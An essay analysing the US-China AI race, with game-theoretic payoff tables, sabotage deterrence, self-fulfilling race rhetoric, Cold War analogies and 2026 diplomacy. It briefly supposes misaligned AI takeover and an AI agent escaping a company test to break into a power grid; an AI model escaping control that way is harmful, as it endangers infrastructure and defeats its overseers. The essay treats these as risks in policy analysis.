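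The gap between the leading American companies is smaller and less stable, since the lead can depend on which of them released a model last. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the same index, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, that lead is roughly four months. Six days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

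A seven-month lead would leave time for some of the proposed precautions, but not all of them. Amodei wants the law to require waits between models, which could add 12 to 18 months over six generations. Only part of that delay would reduce the lead, because a company could keep doing other work while it waited. A follower also finds it easier to catch up than to get ahead, because it can copy what the leader has done. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy, and its progress may slow.

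The length of a lead in months depends on how fast the rival improves. If both sides double their pace, a rival that was seven months behind can reach the leader's current level in three and a half. If only the leader speeds up, the gap widens. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled therefore doesn't by itself show whether the American lead is growing or shrinking, since that also depends on how fast Chinese laboratories are improving.

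The time available to deliberate also depends on who waits. If Anthropic waits alone, OpenAI may overtake it within weeks. If a law makes every American company wait, none of them falls behind its domestic rivals, and together they can use most of their seven-month lead over China. Competition between American companies is therefore a reason for Congress to act rather than leave the decisions to those companies.

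The companies also do not always speed up when a rival becomes more cautious. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that Sam Altman scaled back OpenAI's AI development in September 2026, the same month that Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," Altman wrote. But statements and short pauses require little sacrifice, and both men still cited Chinese competition as a reason to keep developing AI.

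### What would a rival's lead cause?

Enmity strongly affects the model's results. In practice, it depends on what each side thinks would happen if the other won, and Americans who want to stay ahead have quite different views about that.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known case that competition makes AI decisions urgent. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also thought a healthy lead would make safety easier, provided that the United States actually used part of it to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment.

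Amodei raised a less specific worry in September 2026, writing that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". He still wants the leaders to slow down, so he thinks they have a lead and that it is worth giving up some of it.

President Trump has said, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent regards a technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

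These fears support different policies. An American lead protects a hospital's computers from attack by a Chinese model seven months behind only if American models find and fix the weaknesses first, and that depends on how quickly hospitals install the repairs. Someone who fears permanent military domination has to keep China from getting very far ahead, and for that purpose a few months' difference in test scores may not matter much.

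In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. A better model does not obviously outweigh manufacturing, energy, engineers, alliances and logistics. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, Bauschard sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

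### The case against racing

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. They use "racing" to mean letting the wish to reach AGI first drive nearly everything a country does about advanced AI. They identify four assumptions behind racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be.

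They model the choice as a game between two countries and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. Each number is one country's payoff, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | This country races alone | Both race | This country alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than it looks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
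| The prize is smaller than it looks | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. The bottom row is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by cooperating if it trusts the other to do the same.

The result depends almost entirely on the last change. In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better whenever the other country might race. In the bottom row, if the numbers are taken at face value, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is more than one third. It should still race if it is sure the other will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in that case, partly because they think human extinction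 could be much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, the payoff when both race should be below 0, and holding back would be right whatever the rival did.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and argue that this advantage makes a race self-defeating. A state that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. The winner may lose control of an AI that it built in a hurry. If the winner keeps control, a few people in its government will have power that no democratic institution can check. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on this work, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions independently.

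#### Is the prize smaller?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a narrow lead would be decisive. If AI improves in small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A country that is behind can also steal models. They rate AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the top level would stop the best-resourced states. Sabotage could slow the leader too.

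A strong feedback loop would weaken this argument. Suppose a leader seven months ahead begins to improve ten times as fast, while its rival continues at the old pace. Six months later the leader has made 60 months of ordinary progress and the rival has made six, so the gap has grown to 61 months, which might well be decisive.

But a leader 61 months ahead could also stop for a year to let the public catch up without losing its lead. People who argue from urgency often assume both that the winner will get an overwhelming lead and that nobody has time to be careful. Both can be true only at different times. The lead may be narrow when the acceleration begins and wide by the time the riskiest work is over. In that case, time is shortest just before the feedback loop starts, which is when a common rule for all developers would help most.

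Doubts that a lead in AI would be decisive also weaken one argument for restraint, that racing could provoke a preventive war. A country is unlikely to start a war over an advantage it doesn't expect to be decisive. The risk therefore depends on what governments believe, and they could wrongly believe the advantage would be decisive.

#### Is a race more dangerous?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a breakdown caused by many smaller shocks, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving alignment would directly address only one of them. Much of the rest has to be dealt with through agreements, laws and trustworthy institutions, which take time and also require openness, whereas a race encourages secrecy.

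Critics of racing argue that it leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of capability before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful if a company that finds such an ability cannot stop development. Defenders of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to study and can use them as assistants. Both points are true, but they are reasons to spend longer working with each model before building a stronger one.

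They also describe how AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers refrain from attacking partly because the victim could retaliate. Better intelligence from AI might reveal where a state's submarines and missiles are. A state that feared losing these weapons would have to react to more ambiguous warnings, and it might do so even if it was wrong to believe a rival could find them.

These arguments make it plausible that a race adds to the danger, but nobody has measured how much. A reader could accept all of them and still favor racing if they think that misaligned AI is very unlikely and that Chinese domination is likely if the United States slows down.

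#### Is cooperation feasible?

The evidence is weakest on this question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War, but they do not assess how likely cooperation on AI is. They suggest agreed safety tests, joint safety research and ways for each side to verify that the other is keeping its promises. Large computing clusters are relatively easy to find, but inspections could expose commercial or military secrets, and better algorithms may eventually let developers do dangerous work with fewer chips. Enforcement would need to be strong, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that there are few concrete proposals for it.

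They also argue, more hopefully, that a country can influence whether its rival races. Holding back gives the rival less reason to race, while racing may convince it that it has to do the same. A country that holds back can also keep other tools in reserve in case trust fails.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One such tool is the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to build superintelligence to dominate the rest, its rivals would disable the project. They would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expected this, none would try. The name echoes mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

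Deterrence would in principle give everyone more time without requiring trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it worth studying but point out that each state has to know roughly what its rivals are building, believe that they would act, and understand where they draw the line. As of December 2026, nobody has agreed on such a line. A state with very secure data centres might be immune to cyberattack, leaving its rivals to choose between missiles and doing nothing. If they misread what was happening inside the data centres, they might start a war by mistake.

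The delay would also be temporary. Sabotage can destroy a data centre but not a published algorithm, and progress in chips and software would gradually make huge data centres less necessary. Deterrence might give negotiators a few years, at some risk of a war between nuclear powers, but it would not settle what they should agree on.

### What is China trying to build?

The argument from rivalry assumes that China would use any time the United States gave up. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found no support in public statements or the available evidence on investment for the view that China was racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) went further and argued that no one was in such a race yet. They cited low government investment in leading models, researchers who still moved between countries, and companies that still published their models' weights.

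Official Chinese policy emphasises using AI throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, in July 2026. Chinese commentators in Asia Times agreed that tighter American controls would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

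Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that his company's ultimate aim was superintelligence. Such aims are easy to announce, and a shortage of advanced chips limits how far companies can pursue them. But the Chinese state could adopt the same goal later, and if it wanted to keep a project secret, it would not publish the budget. The evidence from 2025 therefore counts against the claim that China was already racing, but it is a much weaker guide to what China would do if it saw an American company approaching superintelligence.

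China's weaker chips make it less likely to pull ahead suddenly, at least for now. Bessent says they are "probably many years behind", though this is a guess from an official with an interest in showing that export controls work. He also says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they may buy under licence, while China tries to build its own. If he is right about how far behind China's chips are, the United States has more time than the seven-month gap between models suggests, because China would struggle to train many stronger models even after catching up with the current ones.

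### What the talks of autumn 2026 changed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. After they met again in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

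Such a channel could be useful even between racing countries. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power grid, American officials could quickly say that it was an accident. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said what would count as an incident. That was still unclear on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

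Bessent raised expectations slightly before the next meeting, in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could matter more than the hotline because, if American and Chinese experts trusted the same test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, for example, their governments could later agree to hold back any model that failed it.

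In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position is easier to take for the country that is behind, since a common limit would bind the country ahead first. American negotiators could still test his offer by asking for specific commitments and inspections.

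Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered the launch of major operations, which is much narrower. Neither version limits how capable an AI either country may build. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

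The American and Chinese governments are now willing to discuss the dangers of AI, but they have not agreed to slow down or to let anyone check what they are building. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes strong joint action very difficult. The talks are not yet enough to justify an American plan that relies on Chinese restraint, but they weaken the claim that there is nobody to negotiate with. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

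## Can claims of urgency make themselves true?

American and Chinese leaders deciding how fast to develop AI have to guess what the other country will do. Each side acts on its guess, and the other revises its guess in response. A mistaken belief that a race is under way could therefore start one.

Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) defines it as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief come true. The main example is an invented bank that is sound until 1932, when depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and the bank fails. The people who spread the rumour can then point to the failure as proof that they were right. Other examples include two countries that believe war is inevitable, answer each other's moves and stockpile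 weapons until they have made war much more likely.

A self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to tell from a correct prediction, because some banks fail after a rumour that was already true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. For a prophecy to count as self-fulfilling, he also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the order of cause and effect. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so their belief is a convention and not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

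Two claims about AI might be self-fulfilling. If people believe that AGI is near, they may give AI companies money, talent and government support that bring it nearer. If people believe that a race is on, they may start racing. Neither belief has to be plainly false at the outset, because Biggs also counts arbitrary beliefs, where a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Forecasts of AGI fit this description, since its arrival date depends partly on how much people spend on it. The mistake about cause and effect is common too. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, complains that executives describe AGI as coming whether anyone likes it or not, as if their own decisions did not affect it.

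### When can talk start a race?

Suppose two countries each choose between being careful and racing. If both are careful, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and its careful rival gets 0. Let p be one country's estimate of the chance that the other will race. Its expected payoffs are:

careful: 4 × (1 − p)

racing: 3 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 3 − p

Racing is worth more than being careful when p is above 1/3. At p = 0.2, being careful is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the country is careful. If speeches and news reports then raise p to 0.4, being careful is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the country races, even though its rival has done nothing new. The rival sees this and races too, because racing is now worth 2 to it and being careful 0, and the people who gave the speeches appear to have been right.

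An equally large change in belief might not have changed what the country does. If p rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the country stays careful. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the country was already racing and now has another reason to race.

Now suppose a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5 − 3p, which is more than 4 − 4p whatever p is. Even a country that is certain its rival will be careful does better by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and talk about the rival's intentions makes little difference because both countries would race anyway.

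In general, the threshold depends on two possible regrets. One is what a country loses by racing against a careful rival (4 − 3 = 1 in the original game). The other is what it loses by being careful against a racing rival (2 − 0 = 2). The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, or 1/3. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, illustrate their argument with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for its rival. If their numbers and those in the final version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game are taken at face value, the thresholds differ greatly:

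| Payoffs | Lost by racing against a careful rival | Lost by being careful against a racing rival | Racing pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Example with 5 for a lone racer | −1 (a gain) | 2 | any value |

The more a government fears an AI race, the harder it is to persuade it to join one. This is a problem for critics who say both that a race would be disastrous and that careless talk could start one. If leaders agreed that a race would be disastrous, they would need to be nearly certain that their rival was racing before they joined in. The critics can reply that leaders do not yet agree, and that how certain they need to be depends on how dangerous they think a race is.

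Talk can also change the payoffs. Suppose officials become convinced that losing to a racing rival would be a catastrophe, with a payoff of −4 rather than 0. The threshold in the original game falls from 1/3 to 1/7, so a country that was careful at p = 0.2 now races, even though it has learned nothing new about its rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that compares this kind of thinking to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. So if officials do now see a prisoner's dilemma, exaggerated talk about the prize may be part of the reason.

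Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the decision to build superintelligence depends on a single estimate. An American government thinks that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that China is 20 per cent likely to build it if the United States does not. The government considers these two outcomes equally bad, so building looks safer. If it had put China's chance at 5 per cent, waiting would have looked safer.

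Researchers disagree about which game is closer to reality. Writing in Time in 2023, Katja Grace argued that the winner of an AI race might be the AI, in which case rushing is a losing move. She wrote that the game also depends on factors such as how much safety a slower pace adds, whether one side's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues instead that the first country to get AGI would have an almost permanent advantage, so each side has an incentive to launch an unsafe system before the other can.

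The answer may differ between companies and governments. A company that races alone can win customers and investors while the rest of the world bears most of the risk, so its payoffs probably look more like the prisoner's dilemma. A government has to consider its whole population, which makes mutual restraint more valuable to it. If so, false claims about a rival do more damage between governments than between companies, because companies have reasons to race whatever they believe about their rivals.

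### Has talk of a race with China changed anything?

Researchers raised this worry well before ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from the risks of an actual race. The risks of an actual race include less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced ambitious goals. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on their paper to argue that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely even if it is only a narrative, because people come to see anything that slows research as an obstacle.

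Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a stronger position in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argue in The Wire China that the existing race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also quotes a passage saying that many prominent promoters of the story stand to gain from it through investment or lighter regulation.

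"Fiction" is a strong word for a claim about another government's intentions. The narrower charge relevant here is that if China is not racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

There is some evidence for each step of that process, though not much for the last. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces American fears to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The Pentagon's budget request for AI then rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. On the effect in China, Transformer reports a Chinese participant's remark at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, just after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opened with a line about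 a race for global dominance. The participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* raises a more alarming possibility, that China might act pre-emptively if it took talk of Western domination seriously.

One remark is weak evidence for such a large claim, and American policy has not consistently matched the rhetoric. The Biden administration tried to win the race by denying China chips. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defined winning as having the world run on American technology, and argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips too. Rendall and colleagues note that a government fully committed to a race would not repeatedly loosen its chip controls. If people can use the same belief to justify opposite policies, the belief alone does not explain what they do.

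Biggs raises a related problem with one of Merton's examples. Merton thought that white Americans denied black Americans a good education because they believed them less intelligent. Biggs suspects that hatred and fear came first and that the belief was mostly a rationalisation, in which case correcting it would have changed little. Similarly, a company that cites China when it opposes a safety law might have opposed the law anyway. Its claims about China could still persuade legislators, but the company's own conduct would not be an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

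### Does believing that AGI is near bring it nearer?

O'Sullivan describes how claims of urgency could make themselves true. Investors put in money because AGI seems close, researchers join the companies that appear to be building the future, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own industry. Other approaches to AI lose funding and staff, so the predicted kind advances because people predicted it.

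*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on research into technological expectations to argue that promoters create the impression of a rapidly closing opportunity, which makes investors afraid of missing out. A technology with vague uses attracts more kinds of investor than one with a single purpose, such as a new form of insulin. A promise to transform civilisation at some distant date is also almost impossible to disprove, so excitement about it can last. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate how much would have been invested in AI without the promises.

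Moore's law is a well-known example of an expectation that helped fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers came to plan around that pace, partly because each expected its competitors to keep up, and from the 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps. But the expectation could speed progress only while engineers found ways to meet it, and progress slowed as chips approached physical limits.

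Believing that human-level AI is near has not been enough to produce it. O'Sullivan notes that since about the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have been promising it within a couple of decades. Fear of a rival has also started a race before. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason, and the United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own, partly for fear of falling behind. All three governments spent heavily, but by the early 1990s none had anything close to AGI.

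Much of today's progress also came from people who were not trying to build AGI quickly. Nvidia developed its graphics chips for video games. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Companies now pay for AI because it writes useful code, and they would do so even if nobody had heard of superintelligence. Expectations still matter, because companies build data centres years before they can earn the money back. Investors have sometimes paid for expectations alone. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within a few months without a product.

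If the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, doubling the stock brings any given level forward by only seven months. By this rough calculation, excitement about AGI would have to account for about nine in every ten chips to have brought today's level forward by two years. Excitement could more plausibly matter by raising the growth rate. If the stock would only double each year without it, the growth that now takes five years would take more than eight and a half.

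### Bombs, missiles and AI laboratories

#### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The letter also noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for experiments. The large American effort began only after a British committee reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war.

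Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 its leaders decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. American investigators found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested a bomb in July 1945.

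Without the fear of a German bomb, the United States would probably not have spent so much on an untested idea in wartime. Other countries knew about fission, so somebody might well have built a bomb later. Germany never built one, but the fear that it would helped to produce an American bomb and then a race with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, which suggested secret work. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The Manhattan Project also continued after the original reason for it had gone, so correcting a mistaken belief may not stop a race that the belief has started.

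#### The missile gap

Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* describes American fears in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. In November 1957, a month after the launch of the first Sputnik satellite, the Gaither committee warned President Eisenhower that Soviet long-range missiles might leave American bombers almost completely vulnerable by 1959. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles.

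The United States nevertheless built up to 1,054 long-range missiles by 1967. In a speech that September, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union expanded its own force during the 1960s and had about 1,600 missiles by the arms agreement of 1972, so there was now a real gap.

This comes closest to Merton's pattern, but the claim was not the only cause. The Air Force had begun its missile programmes before the scare, and the Kennedy administration kept building after it knew that the gap did not exist. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to expand, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Without the claim, the United States would probably have built fewer missiles and the Soviet Union might have built up more slowly, but it is much less likely that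 the competition would have ended.

#### Laboratories founded to make AI safe

People who feared AI founded several of the leading AI companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said a year later that AI was his "number one risk" for the century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In a May 2015 email that later came out in court, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. They and others launched OpenAI that December. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace then left to found Anthropic, as Transformer recounts.

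Each group believed that somebody else would build dangerous AI anyway, and so became another competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually make a race more dangerous. The founders could answer that they also brought safety research into the industry, and that a single company with no competitors might have been worse.

Without OpenAI, Google would still have had the Transformer, the chips and DeepMind. But it had been cautious about releasing chatbots publicly, and it hurried to release one after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI therefore probably brought the commercial race forward, though nobody can say by how many years. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose not to release it at the time. That restraint may have delayed the public race by a few months, but OpenAI started it anyway.

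Altman also made a claim about China that seems to have persuaded fewer people. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, he warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official concluded this was just a sales pitch. OpenAI later raised billions of dollars mainly from private investors such as Microsoft, who could expect a commercial return.

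### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In a footnote, Merton named the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the prediction fails. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the worst of the predicted damage did not happen. Scientists can credit the warning with much of this outcome because they could measure the gases in the atmosphere as production fell.

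A warning that proves wrong because people acted on it looks much like a false alarm. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored years as two digits. Companies and governments made expensive repairs, and little went wrong. But countries that had done much less also had few problems, which suggests that part of the danger was exaggerated.

The people who called for an AI slowdown in 2026 hoped their warnings would delay AI and so prove wrong. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Later that month, Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman decided to scale back some of OpenAI's work. If warnings make AI arrive later than forecasters now expect, critics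 may cite the delay as proof that there was never any hurry.

In the original game, a warning about danger can undo the effect of talk about a rival. Suppose the warning convinces both governments that racing is worth less than they thought, so that a lone racer gets 2 instead of 3, and each country gets 1 instead of 2 if both race. The threshold rises from 1/3 to 2/3. A country that puts the chance of its rival racing at 0.4 now does better by being careful, with an expected payoff of 2.4, than by racing, with an expected payoff of 1.6.

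But the same warning can have the opposite effect on another listener. Saying that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity also makes it look more valuable to develop. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, responded to calls for restraint by citing the risk of losing ground to competitors. A warning is more likely to prevent the danger it describes if it comes with evidence that rivals will slow down too. Hyams argues that Chinese companies would probably do so because much of their progress comes from distillation, or training their models on the output of stronger American ones. He sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for limits on AI, and his argument concerns Chinese companies' ability to advance, so it is little evidence of how fast they intend to move.

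### How could anyone tell these effects apart?

Biggs describes methods that researchers could adapt to AI. To find out whether belief drives spending, they could record what investors and officials expected at one date and compare it with what they spent later, allowing for the models' abilities, revenue and the price of chips. If companies whose leaders expect AGI soon spend no more than similar companies whose leaders doubt it, profit is probably the main reason for the spending. Claims that later turn out to be false would be especially informative. If a budget rose after a mistaken report about a Chinese model, the model's real abilities could not have caused the increase. METR's November 2026 report is a weaker test, because companies that speed up after reading it may be responding to real progress.

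Private records would help show whether officials and executives believe they are in a race with China or are using it as an excuse. If they cite China in public but hardly mention it when they decide what to build, the race is probably a justification for something they wanted anyway. Altman's email to Musk is useful evidence because he wrote it to a prospective partner, not to the public.

Researchers could also run simulated crises with experienced officials, giving randomly chosen groups different information about a rival's plans and the danger of AI. Biggs cautions that experimenters find it hard to change people's beliefs, so such studies tend to understate the effect of belief. Even so, researchers could learn which game the officials think they are playing by asking them whether they would still race if they were certain that the other side would be careful. If most said yes, correcting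 false claims about China's intentions would do little to prevent a race, and negotiators would have to change what each side expects to gain from winning it.

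## Has urgency been used to avoid oversight and public consent?

Critics think companies have cited an AI race with foreign rivals when asking for relief from rules they already disliked, and that politicians have cited it when voters asked why they had no say. Since 2025, companies and officials have left a public record of what they asked for and why, so outsiders can check much of this charge.

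### How an issue becomes an emergency

The theory of securitisation comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They describe a process with four steps:

1. A speaker with some authority declares that something people value, such as their nation, faces a threat to its survival.
2. The speaker says that ordinary procedures are too slow and proposes a way around them.
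3. An audience whose agreement matters, such as a parliament or the voters, accepts the claim.
4. Exceptional measures follow, or at least become possible. Examples are secret decisions, suspended rights and spending without the usual scrutiny.

A speaker who declares a threat has only made what they call a "securitising move". The move fails if the audience doesn't accept it.

The threat may be real. In May 1940, with German forces in northern France, the British Parliament took a single day to give the government sweeping control over people and property. In 2002 and 2003, American and British leaders won support for a war by warning of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Both cases went through the same steps, so finding those steps in the debate about AI does not show whether the danger is real. Buzan and colleagues still generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary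 politics, where opponents have more chance to object.

There are two rival claims of this kind about AI. One is that China is the threat and American companies should be freed from rules to meet it. The other is that AI itself is the threat and the government needs more control over those same companies. Much of what each side wants is ordinary legislation, which representatives can debate, amend and repeal. Passing a law in the normal way is not an exceptional measure, even if the speeches for it are alarming. A better sign of securitisation is an attempt to bypass someone who would normally have a say.

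### What companies and officials asked for

#### OpenAI's proposals of March 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules* quotes OpenAI's claim that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", which OpenAI supported by citing DeepSeek's success. OpenAI wanted the government to protect companies' freedom to train models on copyrighted work under "fair use", the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. It wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use. News organisations and other copyright owners were suing OpenAI at the time.

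OpenAI also wanted federal law to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills then pending in state legislatures. In return for pre-emption, OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). OpenAI was openly trying to replace binding state rules with a voluntary federal arrangement.

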